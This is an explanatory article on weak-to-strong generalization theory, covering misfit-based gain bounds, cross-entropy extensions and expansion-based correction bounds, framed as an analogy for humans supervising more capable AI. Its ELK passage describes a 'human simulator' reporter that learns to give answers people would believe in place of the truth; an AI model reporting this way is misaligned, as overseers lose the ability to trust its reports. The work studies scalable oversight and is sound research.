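# How a supervisor's error pattern limits what a stronger student can gain from its labels

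## The setting: a student trained on flawed labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong machine-learning model can become more accurate than the weaker model that supplied all its training labels. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as the sentiment of a review or the best move in a chess position. The labels come from the supervisor, which may be a small model, a person or a handwritten rule, and the stronger model is the student. Training pushes the student to agree with the supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong, but in experiments the student often ends up more accurate. Theorists have since proved several bounds on this improvement, which depend on where the supervisor's mistakes lie as well as how many there are.

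Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, which is hard to study directly. Developers steer models largely through human ratings of their outputs, and these ratings become less useful once the raters can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones. In the experiment, a small language model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a large one takes the place of the more capable system. The researchers have the correct labels for the task, so they can check afterwards what the large model learned.

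### Two stages of training

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, a learning rule fits the supervisor to n examples whose observed labels may be noisy. The fit is imperfect because n is limited, the labels are noisy, or the supervisor's model is too simple for the task. In the second stage, the supervisor assigns labels, called pseudolabels, to m new inputs, and a learning rule fits the student to them. The student has no access to the target, the noise or the original n examples.

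The inputs in stage two must be new to the supervisor, because otherwise it could pass on answers it had memorised. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) therefore specifies a held-out set, so that the supervisor has no access to the true labels of the inputs it labels. For comparison, Burns and colleagues train a copy of the strong model on true labels. This clean-label student shows how well the strong model could have done with perfect supervision.

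Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the difference in strength between student and supervisor to their representations, the features that a pretrained model computes from an input. Training on the task then fits only a simple function of those features, often a single linear layer. The student class is the set of functions that the student can reach this way. A student may therefore be stronger because its features suit the task, even if it cannot compute everything its supervisor computes.

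### The truth, or a model of the supervisor

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what a student learns from labels that are sometimes wrong. They imagined a system that predicts what a security camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, that answers questions about what is really happening in the room. People supply the answers used to train the reporter. The reporter could become a direct translator, which states what the system's own predictions imply, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly. If a person ever labels an example wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake and so fits the data better.

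In weak-to-strong training, the labels contain mistakes from the start, so a student that imitates the supervisor perfectly has the lowest possible training error. Burns and colleagues therefore expect plain training on unlimited data to end in perfect imitation. This assumes the student can imitate the supervisor, which depends on the student class.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example where the outcome depends on the student, even though the labels stay the same. The supervisor classifies the sentiment of documents with two rules. It labels any text containing "incredible" as positive and any text containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves other texts unlabeled. A student that assigns one weight to each word can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything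 else. It then fits the rules' labels exactly and has learned nothing beyond the two rules. A linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors, did better than the rules on the texts they covered and reasonably well on the rest.

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may overstate how well a student can learn from flawed labels. Future systems will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave, which would make a human supervisor's mistakes easy to imitate. Today's large models, by contrast, may lack the features needed to imitate a small model. They also worry that pretraining text already contains examples of human-level performance on the test tasks, so the right answers may be unusually easy to elicit.

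### Error, gain and misfit

Suppose first that the answers are numbers. Let f be the target, the true function from inputs to answers, and g the supervisor. The supervisor error is the function e = g − f, which records for each input how far off the supervisor is and in which direction. Its average square over inputs, written E[e²], is the supervisor's mean squared error. For a student s, two further quantities matter:

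- gain = E[(g − f)²] − E[(s − f)²], the supervisor's error minus the student's;
- misfit = E[(s − g)²], the disagreement that remains between the trained student and its own training labels.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the gain is positive. Computing the gain requires true labels, but estimating the misfit requires only the two models and some unlabelled inputs. Charikar and colleagues define the student as the member of its class with the smallest misfit, and call the task realizable when the class contains the target. They prove that this student's gain is at least as large as its misfit if the task is realizable and the class contains every weighted average of its members.

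Their proof is geometric, because mean squares behave like squared lengths. Picture every function as an arrow whose squared length is the average of its squared values. The mean squared error between two functions is then the squared distance between the tips of their arrows. Two functions h and k stand at a right angle when their product averages to zero, since in that case

E[(h + k)²] = E[h²] + 2E[hk] + E[k²] = E[h²] + E[k²],

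which is Pythagoras' theorem. If the student class consists of all linear combinations of some fixed features, it forms a flat surface through the origin, and the best-fitting student sits at the foot of the perpendicular dropped from the supervisor onto that surface. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use this picture to divide the supervisor error in two. The student reproduces the part that lies along the surface, its inherited error, and loses the perpendicular part, the filtered error.

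In classification, Lang and colleagues measure error as the probability that two labellings disagree on a random input. The student's error is its disagreement with the true labels, and the counterpart of misfit is its disagreement with the supervisor's pseudolabels. With only two possible labels, each disagreement between student and supervisor either corrects a mistake or introduces a new one. Misfit is the sum of these two shares, and the student's gain is the share of corrections minus the share of new mistakes. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 10% of inputs and is right on four-fifths of them gains six percentage points. If it is right on only one-fifth, it loses six. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that the student has improved, and a theory of classification has to explain why corrections should outnumber new mistakes.

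Classifiers that output probabilities allow a finer measure of error and misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju measure error by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, and misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the supervisor's probabilities. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared.

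### A supervisor with two kinds of mistake

A small example, adapted from a construction by Li and Cai, shows the division at work. Each input consists of three independent coin flips u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with even odds. Every square is 1 and the product of any two different flips averages to zero, so the flips are three arrows of length one at right angles to each other. The target is u. The student can represent any combination αu + βz and has no access to v. The supervisor outputs u + az + bv for some fixed numbers a and b, so its mean squared error is

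E[(az + bv)²] = a² + b².

Least-squares training picks the α and β that minimise the misfit, which works out as

E[(αu + βz − u − az − bv)²] = (α − 1)² + (β − a)² + b².

The minimum lies at α = 1 and β = a, so the student is u + az. It keeps a² of the supervisor's error, and its misfit and gain both equal b². With a = 1 and b = 2, the supervisor's error is 5, the student's is 1, and the gain is 4. Listing the four kinds of input with u = +1 shows where the improvement comes from.

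| z | v | Supervisor's label | Student's output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The student cannot distinguish the top two rows, whose labels, 4 and 0, occur equally often, so its best prediction for both is the average, 2. In the lower two rows, the labels 2 and −2 average to 0. Averaging removes the contribution of v but keeps that of z, because the student has access to z and z reliably predicts the labels. More pseudolabels would not change the result, since u + z is already the best fit over all possible inputs.

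The stronger model may be the one without access to v because it can rely on simpler cues. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognising a car's brand from a photograph. A strong model might use the logo, while a weak one relies on the many details of the body design. The weak model's mistakes about body design then act as noise for a model that uses logos. Only experiments can show how much of a real supervisor's error lies outside the student's features in this way, and a large network with all its weights free to change can represent far more than a linear layer on fixed features.

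### What to ask about an error pattern

An accuracy score measures the size of the supervisor's error, but that size alone does little to determine how much the student gains. If we swap the two numbers in the example, so that a = 2 and b = 1, the supervisor's error is still 5, but the student's rises to 4 and the gain falls to 1. The pattern of errors also matters for language models. When Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with equal error rates but different patterns of mistakes, the students' results varied widely.

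The exchange changed how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent, which depends on both the supervisor and the particular student. A student with access to v will copy its supervisor completely, so its gain is zero.

Errors also differ in whether they would recur if the supervisor were refitted on a new sample. Dong and colleagues separate the supervisor's variance, which comes from noise in its few labelled examples and would change with the sample, from its bias, which comes from what its features cannot express and would remain. Lang and colleagues stress that a trained supervisor is a fixed function, so even an error due to variance is repeated every time the supervisor labels the same input. If the value a = 1 arose by accident from one unlucky training sample, the student still inherits it in full, just as it would inherit a bias.

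With several supervisors, it also matters whether they share the same errors. A second supervisor that outputs u − z + 2v is as accurate as one that outputs u + z + 2v, and their average is u + 2v, from which the student recovers the target exactly. If both had erred by +z, averaging would not have removed the error. The two supervisors do share the error 2v, but this does no harm because the student filters it out. In practice, supervisors can share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, because they failed on the same items.

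### Three goals

"Better than its supervision" can mean three things. The student may beat the labels it trained on, which determines whether training it was worthwhile. It may beat the best single supervisor available, which matters to anyone who could simply use that supervisor. Or it may match the clean-label student, in which case the flaws in the labels did no harm. Li and Cai point out that none of these implies another, and the coin flips provide a counterexample to each implication. All entries below are mean squared errors, and the student can still represent only u and z.

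| Target | Labels used for training | Student | Training labels | Best single supervisor | Clean-label student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u + z + 2v, the only supervisor | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| u | u + z + 2v, with u + ½z also on offer | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| u + 2v | u + 3v, the only supervisor | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| u + v | average of u + v + 2z and u + v − 2z | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

When the target is u + 2v, the student does as well as one trained on clean labels but still much worse than its supervisor, because it cannot represent part of the target. When trained on the averaged labels, the student does better than either supervisor alone but worse than their average, which happens to equal the target.

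Li and Cai compare two families of supervisors, each with an average error of 5, on a fixed target. The part of the target that the students cannot represent has squared length 2. In one family, most of the supervisors' error lies outside the student class, and the students' average error is 3. In the other, most of it lies inside the class, and the students' average error is 6, which is worse than their supervisors'.

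Burns and colleagues combine the first and third goals in one number, the performance gap recovered. It is the student's improvement over its supervisor divided by the clean-label student's improvement over that supervisor. It equals 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the clean-label student. With squared errors, the first row of the table gives (5 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 80%. Dong and colleagues also compare the student with a strong model trained directly on the n labelled examples used to train the supervisor. A student can recover most of the gap and still do worse than that model, in which case it would have been better to train the strong model on those examples directly.

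## Gain as misfit: errors the student cannot represent

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues limits the student's error to the supervisor's error minus the misfit. It applies to realizable tasks and to student classes that are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. For a target f, a supervisor g and the student s that fits g best,

E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(g − f)²] − E[(s − g)²].

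This holds for any supervisor, regardless of its training or the pattern of its mistakes. If the assumptions are met, the theorem therefore guarantees a minimum gain without any true labels.

### Why the bound holds

The best-fitting student is the point of the class nearest to the supervisor, which geometers call the projection of g onto the class. Draw a straight line from this point to the target:

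w(t) = s + t(f − s), with t between 0 and 1.

Both ends of the line belong to the class, so by convexity every point between them does too. The misfit at w(t) is

E[(w(t) − g)²] = E[(s − g)²] + 2t E[(f − s)(s − g)] + t² E[(f − s)²].

No point on the line can have a smaller misfit than s, so the last two terms cannot add up to a negative number. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink towards zero gives

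E[(f − s)(s − g)] ≥ 0.

Now write f − g as (f − s) + (s − g) and expand the supervisor's error:

E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − s)²] + E[(s − g)²] + 2E[(f − s)(s − g)].

Because the last term is not negative, dropping it gives the theorem. In the picture of functions as arrows, the supervisor, the student and the target form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least a right angle. The squares of the two sides that meet at the student therefore add up to at most the square of the third side. Mathematicians call this the Pythagorean inequality.

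If the class consists of all linear combinations of some fixed features, the line can also extend past s in the other direction, so t may be negative. The same argument then shows that E[(f − s)(s − g)] cannot be positive, so it must be zero and the gain equals the misfit. If the class has an edge, the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose the student can represent αu only for α between 0 and 1, the target is ½u, and the supervisor is 2u, where u is one of the earlier coin flips. The closest the student can get to the supervisor is u, so its misfit is 1, while its error falls from 2.25 to 0.25, a gain of 2.

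The proof also assumes that the student minimises the misfit exactly. Li and Cai give a counterexample in which the learner halves every label, as heavy regularization might. With a constant target of 1 and a perfect supervisor, this learner outputs ½. Its misfit is ¼, but its error is ¼ higher than its supervisor's, even though its class contains the target.

When all the assumptions hold, all of the misfit is improvement. Charikar and colleagues conclude, counterintuitively, that developers might look for supervisors that the student disagrees with a lot.

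### When the target lies outside the student class

That advice becomes risky without realizability. Let the student class be a linear subspace, and write |h|² for the mean square E[h²]. Any function h splits into Ph, its projection onto the subspace, and Qh, the remainder, and the two are at right angles. The supervisor is g = f + e, where e is its error, so the student it trains is

s = Pg = Pf + Pe.

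Subtracting the target, f = Pf + Qf, leaves s − f = Pe − Qf. These two parts are at right angles, and so are the two parts of e. Hence

- student's error = |Pe|² + |Qf|²;
- supervisor's error = |Pe|² + |Qe|²;
- gain = |Qe|² − |Qf|².

Both models make the inherited error Pe. The student avoids the filtered error Qe, but it also misses Qf, the part of the target that it cannot represent and that its supervisor may have got right. Even perfect labels would not help with Qf, so |Qf|² is the error of the clean-label student. Li and Cai prove this identity and extend it to weighted combinations of supervisors. The misfit, by contrast, mixes the two remainders:

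misfit = |g − s|² = |Qf + Qe|².

The coin flips show that misfit can be a misleading measure of gain. If the supervisor outputs u + z + v, the earlier student, which has no access to v, learns u + z, with a misfit of 1. Whether the student has improved on the supervisor depends on whether v was an error or part of the correct answer.

| Target | Supervisor error e | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error | Gain | Misfit |
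|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | z + v | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u + v | z | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the target is u, then v is a mistake and the student is right to drop it. If the target is u + v, the supervisor's only mistake is z. The student copies z and drops v, even though v is correct. The labels, the student and the misfit are the same in both cases.

It is possible to say how far the gain can stray from the misfit. Call the misfit M and the clean-label student's error A. Since |Qf + Qe| = √M and |Qf| = √A, the length of Qe lies somewhere between |√M − √A| and √M + √A. Squaring these limits and subtracting A gives

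M − 2√(MA) ≤ gain ≤ M + 2√(MA).

With M = A = 1, the gain can be anything from −1 to 3. Li and Cai construct an example that reaches both ends with the same supervisor, which outputs 2u + z + v. The gain is −1 if the target is ½u + v and 3 if the target is −½u − v. Unlimited unlabelled data would not distinguish the two cases, because the supervisor and the student behave identically in both.

The lower limit is positive only when M is more than four times A. So we can infer a gain from a large misfit only if we already know that the student could do the task well with clean labels. If A is one hundredth of M, the gain is within 20% of the misfit.

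### A finite number of pseudolabels

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for convex classes that only come close to the target, and for students that train on a limited number of pseudolabels. Let ε be the smallest error that any member of the class achieves on the target, n the number of pseudolabels and C a measure of how complex the class is. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

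student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼).

The notation O(·) omits constant factors. For a linear class, ε is A above, and √ε corresponds to the slack of 2√(MA). √ε shrinks slowly, because halving it requires reducing the student's best possible error to a quarter of its value.

The fourth roots come from two steps. With n pseudolabels, the trained student's misfit is within about n^(−½) of the smallest possible misfit. By the Pythagorean inequality, the student's squared distance from the ideal student is then at most of the same order. Bounding the difference between the two students' errors requires taking the square root of that squared distance, which gives n^(−¼). Halving these terms therefore takes sixteen times as many pseudolabels. Because the constants are unspecified, the bound shows how fast the terms shrink but not how large they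 are in a particular experiment.

### Synthetic tasks, and what happens when the roles are swapped

Charikar and colleagues compared gain and misfit directly by building tasks whose true answers they knew. Each task was a random linear function of 16 "true" features, which a randomly initialised five-layer network computed from the input. The supervisor, a two-layer network, and the student, an eight-layer network, each learned its own features from ten such tasks with 2,000 examples per task. On each of 100 new tasks, the supervisor then fitted a linear layer to true labels, and the student fitted one to the supervisor's labels on fresh inputs.

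The gain was close to the misfit across the 100 tasks. This was also true when the researchers gave the student the true features, which made the tasks realizable, and when they created both models' features by adding random noise to the true network's weights, with a standard deviation five times as large for the supervisor. For a linear layer on the true features, the theory predicts that the gain exactly equals the misfit if training finds the best fit. In the other two set-ups, the close match suggests that the students could represent nearly all of the target. The gain also stayed close to the misfit when the researchers passed the linear layer's output through a nonlinear function, which makes the function class non-convex, so the theorem does not cover it.

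They then swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. The plot of gain against misfit became a mirror image of the original, with the gain about equal to minus the misfit. The identity above explains this. A supervisor with good features has an error e close to zero, so the misfit is close to |Qf|² and the gain is close to −|Qf|².

The same reversal occurred without any swap when the networks were pretrained on only five tasks of 250 examples each. The eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one and lost accuracy as its student. A developer who sees only the misfit therefore cannot tell whether a larger model will gain accuracy or lose it.

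### Predicting the properties of molecules

Charikar and colleagues tested the relation between gain and misfit on ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop, three datasets of measured molecular properties. The student was MolBERT, a language model for chemical structures with 12 layers and a hidden size of 768 (the number of values it computes for each token at each layer), pretrained for 100 epochs. The supervisors had two layers and hidden sizes from 8 to 96, and were pretrained for only two epochs. The researchers fitted a linear layer on each model's fixed features. On all three datasets, the gain broadly followed the misfit.

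The bound also suggests that, among students that have learned from different supervisors, we should choose the one for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. On Lipop, a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best student when results were averaged over three splits of the data.

| Supervisor's hidden size | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's error |
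|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The ranking is nearly right, but in every row the student's error is higher than the value in the middle column, by 0.04 to 0.17. The students therefore gained less than their misfit, which could not happen under the assumptions of the simple theorem. The slack from imperfect features and limited data was large enough to matter.

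The other two datasets show larger departures. On ESOL, a dataset of solubility in water, the rule again chose the best student, but the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative for four of the eight supervisors. A best-fitting student whose class contains the target cannot produce a negative difference, because the target's own misfit would equal the supervisor's error and the student would fit at least as well. For the supervisor of hidden size 12, the difference was 0.008, but the student's error was 3.44. On FreeSolv, the rule chose a student with an error of 5.00 when the best one had an error of 3.84.

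The rule also saves less labelling than it may seem to, because measuring the supervisor's error takes true labels, and anyone who has those could test the students on them directly. Its success on Lipop is better read as evidence that the misfit helps predict the gain. Further tests on scoring essays by learners of English and on rating French reviews of public services found largely the same relation between misfit and gain.

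### From squared error to cross-entropy

Most language-model training uses cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju noticed that the geometric argument carries over to a whole family of error measures called Bregman divergences. Take a smooth, strictly convex function ψ and draw its tangent at y. The divergence D(x, y) is the height of ψ above that tangent at x:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y).

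Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives the squared error (x − y)². Choosing ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities of a yes-or-no event. In every case, substituting the definition shows that

D(f, g) = D(f, s) + D(s, g) + (f − s)(ψ′(s) − ψ′(g)).

Suppose that the student minimises the average of D(s, g) over a convex class that contains f. If we move from s towards f, the average of the last term is exactly the rate at which that objective starts to change. At a minimum this rate cannot be negative, so dropping the term gives

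E[D(f, s)] ≤ E[D(f, g)] − E[D(s, g)].

For classification, the cross-entropy of a prediction equals its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities plus a constant that depends only on the task. The constant cancels, so the student's cross-entropy is at most the supervisor's minus the misfit.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same inequality in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They also gave a version for n pseudolabels and an imperfect student class. Its slack is O(√ε) plus terms that shrink like n^(−½), faster than the n^(−¼) in the earlier regression bound.

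Convexity is harder to satisfy here. A standard classification layer, or head, computes a weighted sum of features and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. The average of two such heads is usually not another such head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student be a weighted average of k heads and train the heads and the weights together. The inequality then holds with an extra term of O(1/√k) for two classes and O(√(c/k)) for c classes.

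The proof approximates an average over very many heads by drawing k of them at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in the average, and averaging those k. The approximation error shrinks as k grows. The theorem also requires that the heads not assign probabilities too close to zero, which a penalty on large weights can enforce.

### Experiments with mixtures of heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated the synthetic experiment with classification tasks and 100 heads. Gain and misfit stayed close with 2, 10 and 50 classes, but the relation became noisier with 100 classes, which is consistent with the term √(c/k).

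The language model GPT-2 supervised three larger versions of itself, GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, on four language datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss. On three of the four datasets, accuracy never fell as student size increased, although the theorem bounds cross-entropy, not accuracy. The trend was the same in image classification, where the older network AlexNet supervised two stronger vision models.

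Using more heads brought the gain closer to the misfit, but adding heads beyond a certain number helped little. ImageNet was the exception because it has 1,000 classes, far too many for 100 heads to make the extra term small.

On the real datasets, however, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to a lack of realizability, since the students had a noticeable test loss even after training on true labels. To check, they replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels. Gain and misfit then matched much more closely.

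This check replaces the target f with Pf, the output of the clean-label student, which removes Qf from the squared-error identity. For a linear student, the gain measured against Pf then equals the misfit exactly, whatever f was. The better agreement supports the diagnosis of the shortfall, but it does not mean that the students gained that much on the actual task.

### The order of the arguments

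The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the inequality applies only when the student is trained to minimise D(s, g), with its own probabilities first. Ordinary cross-entropy training on a supervisor's probabilities minimises D(g, s) instead, so the inequality does not cover it.

Suppose a student cannot tell two equally common inputs apart, and its supervisor gives a probability of 0.5 for one and 0.99 for the other. Ordinary training teaches the student the average probability, 0.745. Training with the reversed divergence averages the log-odds instead, which gives a probability of 0.909. In the table, the true probability is the same for both inputs. Errors are divergences from the true probability, and each misfit is the quantity that the student's training minimised.

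| True probability | Training | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ordinary | 0.256 | 0.077 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | reversed | 0.256 | 0.0004 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| 0.745 | ordinary | 0.370 | 0 | 0.370 | 0.193 |
| 0.745 | reversed | 0.370 | 0.114 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

With reversed training, the gain equals the misfit for both targets. With ordinary training, the gain is smaller than the misfit in the first row, even though the class is convex and contains the target. But the guarantee covers only the improvement over the supervisor. When the true probability is 0.745, only ordinary training produces a perfect student.

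*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary misfit does bound a different quantity, the improvement in D(s, f), where the target f comes second. The analysis averages over randomly drawn supervisors. D(s, f) is an awkward measure of success because, if the true label is simply "yes", it is infinite for any student that gives "no" some probability.

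Reversing the divergence can make training harder. For a single head, ordinary cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The reversed objective is not convex, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju name this as one possible reason why their accuracies on language tasks were lower than those of Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues also adjusted the whole network, not only its heads.

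The reversed objective also gives confident labels more influence, as the 0.99 label in the example shows. This helps if the supervisor's confident answers tend to be right, which is why Yao and colleagues recommend it, but they warn that it may amplify extreme noise. If the true probability had been 0.5 for both inputs, the reversed student's 0.909 would have been much further off than 0.745.

In their own experiments, students trained with the reversed divergence were more accurate than ordinary students in all 12 comparisons, and matched or beat their supervisors in 10. The experiments used models from the GPT-2 family and two datasets of human preferences between responses.

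Xu and colleagues later fine-tuned whole networks with ordinary and reversed cross-entropy, and their results are less uniform. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness, the reversed loss raised accuracy for all six pairs of models, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. On CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmlessness, it lowered accuracy for all three pairs from the Qwen family, in one case from 96.0% to 94.9%.

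## Correction through neighbours: wrong and missing labels in classification

The misfit theorems require a convex student class. Classifiers that output one label per input do not form such a class, because there is no label halfway between "positive" and "negative". Lang and colleagues instead derive a guarantee from similarities between inputs. An input with a wrong label often resembles others with correct labels. A student that treats similar inputs alike can copy the wrong label only by also misclassifying some of the correctly labelled inputs, which raises its training error.

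The same resemblances also help where the supervisor gives no label. Pseudolabel correction is when a student beats its supervisor on inputs the supervisor labelled, and coverage expansion is when it does well on inputs the supervisor left unlabelled. Either can occur without the other, and the theory has a separate bound for each.

### What the supervisor labels, and how it errs

An input is covered if the supervisor labels it and uncovered if the supervisor abstains. The earlier sentiment rule, based on the words "incredible" and "horrible", covers only reviews that contain one of them. Lang and colleagues analyse each true class separately, for instance the truly positive reviews, because a supervisor may be much more reliable on one class than another. Within a class, α is the share of covered inputs that the supervisor labels wrongly. The theory assumes that α is above zero and below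 one half.

Much of the older theory treats wrong labels as random noise. If one label in ten were flipped at random, regardless of content, no student could predict which labels were wrong, and correct labels would be the majority in any large group of similar inputs. But the two-word rule is fixed, so the chance of a wrong label for any particular review is either 0 or 1. It mislabels every negative review that contains "incredible" and not "horrible", and a student that notices the word "incredible" can learn the mistake.

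Theories of supervision by rules have also tended to leave out what the student can represent. Lang and colleagues applied one such bound, by Fu and colleagues (2020), to the two-word rule. The bound limits the student's error to 4α(1 − α) on covered reviews and to 1 on uncovered ones. With α = 0.10, the limit on covered reviews is 0.36, more than three times the rule's own error, and the limit on uncovered reviews is trivial because error can never exceed 1. A bound that does not account for the student's features cannot guarantee a gain, because it must also hold for the student that assigns one weight to each word and copies the rule exactly.

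### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The theory lets us choose which inputs count as neighbours, as long as the relation is symmetric. For text, a review's neighbours could be its fluent paraphrases, or all reviews within some distance of it in a model's representation. Suppose the rule wrongly labels a review positive when it calls watching a film "an incredible burden". A paraphrase that says "a horrible burden" has the same true sentiment, and the rule correctly labels it negative.

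A student is robust at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same label. A student that copies the rule labels the two versions of this review differently, so it is not robust there.

Expansion describes how well neighbours connect one kind of input to another. A class expands with constant c if the neighbours of any set containing a share p of its correctly labelled inputs include at least a share cp of its wrongly labelled inputs. With c = 0.8, the neighbours of any half of the correctly labelled inputs include at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. If c is close to zero, most wrongly labelled inputs may have no correctly labelled neighbour.

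This condition needs to hold only for sets whose share exceeds some minimum q and that a student in the class could produce, since requiring it of every set would be too strict. Each such set consists of the correctly labelled inputs where some student is both right and robust. The constant c therefore depends on the student class as well as on the data and the supervisor.

### The correction bound

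Consider one class, two possible labels and a student that is robust everywhere. Let r be the share of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right, k the share of wrongly labelled inputs that it corrects, and d its disagreement with the supervisor. Every disagreement either spoils a correct label or corrects a wrong one, so

d = (1 − α)(1 − r) + αk.

The student makes a mistake whenever it spoils a correct label or keeps a wrong one, so

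error = (1 − α)(1 − r) + α(1 − k).

Subtracting d from the error gives

error = d + α − 2αk.

Expansion supplies a minimum for k. Among the correctly labelled inputs, the student gets a share r right, and the neighbours of these inputs include at least a share cr of the wrongly labelled ones. Because the student is robust, it gives those neighbours the same label, which is correct for every input in the class. Hence k ≥ cr. If r is at least three quarters, then k is at least ¾c, and

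error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c).

This is Lang and colleagues' pseudolabel-correction theorem for a fully robust student. It also holds with more than two labels. Without expansion, we could conclude only that the error is at most d + α.

The theorem has two side conditions. The disagreement d must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, which ensures that r is at least ¾, because a robust student with a smaller r would have a d above this bound. The minimum share q must be below ¾(1 − 2α), so that the student's correct answers form a large enough set to expand.

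The bound is lower than the supervisor's error α exactly when

d < 1.5cα.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 10% of covered inputs, c is 0.8, and the student disagrees with the supervisor on 10%. The bound is then 0.10 + 0.10 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.08, so the student is guaranteed to gain at least two percentage points. The break-even disagreement is 0.12. Both side conditions are loose here, allowing a disagreement of up to 0.285 and any q below 0.6.

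A student that is not robust everywhere gets a weaker guarantee. The bound rises by 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of inputs where robustness fails, which is a quarter of that share when α = 0.10. If robustness failed on 8% of inputs, the two-point margin would disappear. The side condition's limit on d then applies to the share of inputs where the student disagrees or is not robust.

Fixing r at three quarters keeps the formula simple but wastes some of the guarantee. Since the student is right on a share (1 − α)r + αk of all covered inputs, we can use k ≥ cr to eliminate r. This gives a tighter version of the theorem, which for a fully robust student reads

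error ≤ (d − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

In the example, c′ is 0.816 and the bound falls from 0.08 to 0.044. At this limit, the student corrects 78% of the wrong labels and replaces 2.4% of the correct ones with wrong ones.

### Inputs without labels

For uncovered inputs, the argument starts from what the student's answers on them imply about nearby covered inputs. Let u be the student's error on the uncovered inputs of a class. The theorem assumes that sets of uncovered inputs expand to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled inputs, with the same constant c.

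The student's mistakes on uncovered inputs have neighbours among at least a share cu of the correctly labelled inputs. A robust student repeats its mistake on these neighbours and so disagrees with correct labels. Its right answers on uncovered inputs have neighbours among at least a share c(1 − u) of the wrongly labelled inputs. It is right on these neighbours too, so it disagrees with wrong labels. Together,

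d ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u),

and solving for u gives

u ≤ (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)).

If q is larger than the right-hand side, the bound is q instead, because small sets need not expand. The bound assumes that d is less than c(1 − q − α).

With the same numbers as before, the error on uncovered inputs is at most (0.10 − 0.08)/0.64, or about 3%, provided q is no larger than this bound. Lang and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that uses only correctly labelled neighbours. For a fully robust student, it is d/(c(1 − α)), or about 14% here.

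Wrongly labelled neighbours improve the guarantee because a student that is right on uncovered inputs has to contradict the wrong labels nearby. This alone could account for a disagreement of 0.08, so only the other 0.02 can be a sign of mistakes. Without wrongly labelled neighbours, all of the disagreement could come from mistakes.

### Where the idea came from

The argument goes back to co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). Each input has two views, such as the words on a web page and the words in links that point to it. Suppose the supervisor uses only one view and the student only the other, and the two views are independent of each other once we know the true class. Lang and colleagues show that this is a special case of their theory. If we count inputs as neighbours when they look the same to the student, the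 student is automatically robust, and independence makes c equal to 1 and q equal to 0. Both bounds then become

error ≤ (d − α) / (1 − 2α).

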